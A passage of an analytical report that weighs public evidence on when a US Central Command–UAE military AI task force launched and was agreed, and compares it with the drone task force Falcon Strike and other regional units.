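AGSI gave no source for the date, did not specify the day and named no one who attended a launch. Its description of the unit, including the city and the 20 specialists, had already appeared in the July release. The analysis also has small errors. It calls Cooper a vice admiral, his rank before he took over Central Command, and it dates G42's chip approval to October 2025, although the Commerce Department announced it in November. The author could have read in the release that a launch was due "in the coming weeks" and assumed by September that it had happened.

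But "late August" is more precise than such a guess would need to be. Nothing in the July release points to the end of August rather than the middle, so somebody may well have told the author the date. It is somewhat more likely to be right than wrong.

Two articles that seem to contradict it are not much use for dating the launch. Gulf News reported on 22 August that the launch was still expected "in the coming weeks", and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East said the same in an article that was online by 26 August. But Gulf News placed Central Command's June trip to the region "last month", which was true only in July, so the newspaper was almost certainly reusing July copy. The MIT Sloan article has no known publication date and could be just as old. Even if the Gulf News report was current, a launch on 29 August would be consistent with it.

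Headlines are also poor evidence of a launch. NewsYemen's late-July article is titled *واشنطن وأبوظبي تطلقان أول قوة مهام عسكرية للذكاء الاصطناعي* ("Washington and Abu Dhabi launch first military AI task force"), but its text, which repeats Central Command's release, puts the formal launch weeks in the future. A search for a launch date returns several similar headlines.

### When did the two sides sign?

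The memorandum was almost certainly unsigned at the end of July. Hawkins told DefenseScoop on the record on 28 July that the two sides had yet to finalise and sign it. He was describing something his own command still had to do, so he is a stronger source on this point than an outside analyst writing about six weeks later.

AGSI's author may have taken the June date from CENTCOM's release, which mentions meetings that month with Emirati defence officials and AI companies. This is a simpler explanation than an agreement in principle, which would not quite fit because, by Hawkins's account, even the text was not yet final.

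The two militaries had chances to reach an understanding around then. On 1 July, Cooper met senior officers from the UAE and ten other countries at a security dialogue in Bahrain, according to a CENTCOM photo caption. It describes the subject only in broad terms, as regional security and closer defence collaboration.

If Hawkins was right about the memorandum and AGSI was right about the launch, the two sides signed between 28 July and the end of August. During that period, Cooper met civilian and military leaders in the UAE and five other countries on a 10-day trip that ended on 15 August (CENTCOM, 2026). The trip would have been an obvious occasion for a signing, although a memorandum of this kind does not need the commander's signature.

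Central Command's account of the trip does not mention the task force or name the Emiratis whom Cooper met. This is weak evidence that nothing was signed, because the account also leaves out Task Force Falcon Strike, the multinational drone unit that Central Command had announced two days earlier, while Cooper was travelling. The account covers awards, re-enlistments and a change of command in Jordan, and its author evidently did not try to list all business with partners.

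The text of the memorandum may never become public. US law gives the State Department 120 days to publish most binding international agreements after they take effect, but exempts classified texts and several kinds of military arrangement. Even without an exemption, the department would not have to publish a memorandum signed in mid-August until mid-December.

### The missing launch notice

Central Command issues many press releases. Page counts on two copies of its website suggest that its archive grew by about 280 releases between early December 2025 and early September 2026, a mostly wartime period. It had issued only 45 in 2025 up to 3 December. Cooper had also promised that the AI team would be "a historic milestone", so a launch without a release is a little surprising.

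The ten newest items in CENTCOM's *Public Releases*, as listed on 4 September, run from 23 July to 1 September. They include the July announcement of the task force but no notice of a launch. Central Command issued no releases on any subject between 15 August and 1 September, when it published an item on strikes on Iran. The lack of a notice is therefore much weaker evidence against a late-August launch than it would be if Central Command had published regularly during that period.

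A short notice could also have appeared on the command's social media accounts or on its separate pages for news articles, videos and Arabic-language releases. Photographs on its website in mid-September show no launch event, but the latest dated caption was from 29 July, so they were very unlikely to show one.

### September to December 2026

Searches for the unit's name in English and Arabic, across news coverage running into December, found nothing firmly dated after the Gulf News article of 22 August, and no report of a signing, a commander, a supplier or a first product. The searches did not separately cover congressional testimony, budget documents, contract notices or military appointments, and they would have missed a contract that didn't name the unit, such as one for "AI support services, Abu Dhabi".

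Some of those records would probably not have mentioned the team anyway. The Pentagon usually sends Congress its budget request in the first half of the year, so the first request likely to reflect a team announced in July is the one due in 2027. Even then, the pay of 20 people could be included in Central Command's general running costs and not listed separately. Regional commanders normally testify to the Senate once a year, and Cooper did so in May, two months before the announcement.

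The searches also found no original statement from the Emirati government. *UAE and US to develop AI military applications* (Combs, 2026), The National's report on the announcement, relied on Central Command's statement. The closest thing to an Emirati account is the second-hand Pakistani report that Emirati officials had listed cybersecurity among the unit's subjects.

This fits the UAE's habits during the war. The government published daily counts of the missiles and drones it faced but never confirmed the strikes it reportedly carried out on Iran. A joint team with the US military is more like the strikes than the daily counts. Iran had also hit American-owned data centres in the UAE, which gave both governments a practical reason not to publish where the team's military AI specialists work.

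The timelines of two other task forces suggest how long an outsider should expect to wait for a result. Task Force 59 held a public exercise within seven weeks of opening. Central Command's Rapid Employment Joint Task Force aims to get new equipment to troops in 60 days or less. By that standard, a team that opened in late August would have delivered something by the end of October. By early December, it would have been open for about 14 weeks with no public results.

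Neither comparison is quite fair. Task Force 59 sought publicity because its boats were meant partly as a deterrent. A program that helps analysts sort intelligence reports does not deter anyone, and publicity about it would mostly help Iran.

Space Forces – Central, the Space Force's headquarters for the region, is a closer comparison for secrecy. It has about 28 specialists, and AGSI notes that many of its activities are classified. Cooper nevertheless said publicly that "space superiority" had been a key enabler in the war with Iran, without describing most of the work behind it. The first official statement about Talon Synapse's results could easily give as little detail and be about as hard to check.

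The task force's work could also appear under another unit's name. In December 2025, 13 days after Central Command announced Task Force Scorpion Strike, a LUCAS attack drone took off from the warship USS Santa Barbara. A photo caption in The Aviationist's *CENTCOM Launches Multinational Attack Drone Task Force ‘Falcon Strike’* (2026) describes the drone as part of Scorpion Strike but operated by Task Force 59. If Central Command's units share hardware this way, they will probably share software too, and a tool built in Abu Dhabi might reach users as an update to an existing system.

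The silence since August could therefore mean that the team is working quietly, or that the memorandum stalled over classified information or ownership and the unit never formally started. Quiet work seems more likely, because AGSI reported a launch and no one has reported a delay. Cancellation is the least likely explanation, because both governments had reason to continue the project while Iran was attacking the UAE, but a 20-person team could close without anyone outside noticing.

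### Task Force Falcon Strike

Central Command announced Task Force Falcon Strike on 13 August 2026, 16 days after Talon Synapse. The unit is to have American and regional staff and use one-way attack drones in the air, on the sea and underwater. The command announced a launch in the headline of its release, but in the text it announced only "efforts to establish" the unit and said it had begun consulting and inviting partners. No country had publicly joined.

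| | Talon Synapse, as announced | Falcon Strike, as announced |
|---|---|---|
| Partners | The UAE | None named |
| Staff | About 20 Americans and Emiratis | Americans and regional representatives, number not given |
| Leadership | Not given | Staff from Special Operations Command Central |
| Equipment or product | AI applications, none named | One-way attack drones, no models named |
| Location | Abu Dhabi | Not given |
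| Timetable | Formal launch "in the coming weeks" | Not given |

Central Command disclosed more about Talon Synapse's membership and location than about Falcon Strike's, but more about who would run Falcon Strike. Falcon Strike's equipment is also better known, because US forces had already used much of it. Breaking Defense's *CENTCOM launches multinational one-way attack drone force* lists LUCAS, the Corsair boat and a 16-foot unmanned boat called GARC as systems that the command first used in combat during the war with Iran. There is no comparable list of software for Talon Synapse.

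The underwater part is the least certain. Central Command has acknowledged using underwater drones in the region, but not using them as attack weapons in combat. The Aviationist said it was unclear whether the United States had such a weapon ready, was still developing one or expected a partner to supply it. An underwater drone would be a serious addition because a defender can see a surface boat coming but might not detect an underwater one until it hit.

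It is also unclear whether all the partners would fly the same drones under one command or bring their own. The Aviationist suggested that Falcon Strike could come to include different national systems. That would be easier to set up because each country could keep control of its own weapons, but drones from several makers would need common software to work together. Neither announcement links this need to the team in Abu Dhabi.

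Central Command did not say whether it had invited the UAE. An invitation seems likely, because the UAE was one of the six countries on Cooper's trip that month and has its own drone industry.

Who ran the July attack on Iran's Bandar Abbas naval base is disputed. In the Falcon Strike announcement, Central Command credited Scorpion Strike with using unmanned boats to strike Iranian port facilities that month. This supports the defence official who had said that Task Force 59 did not carry out the attack.

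The two multinational projects, Talon Synapse and Falcon Strike, were less far along than Scorpion Strike when they were announced. According to CENTCOM, Scorpion Strike's staff had already formed a drone squadron by the day of its announcement. Talon Synapse had a partner and a city but no signed memorandum, and Falcon Strike was at the invitation stage. A CENTCOM announcement can therefore describe either an existing unit or one the command hopes to create, and the headline alone does not show which.

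### Other partners

Central Command has no known agreement with any country besides the UAE to set up a team like Talon Synapse. In July it called the Emirati team the first of its kind, and its list of press releases up to 1 September shows no second one. This check is limited because the list gives only headlines and Central Command may not announce every arrangement.

Other Gulf states work closely with the command in different ways. Bahrain hosts a joint air defence command post, which opened in December 2025. On the day Talon Synapse was announced, Central Command also reported that American and Saudi forces had struck Iran-backed groups in Iraq. Fighting alongside the United States was evidently not enough to get a country a joint AI team. The UAE's G42, large data centres and national security adviser with a personal stake in the technology probably mattered more.
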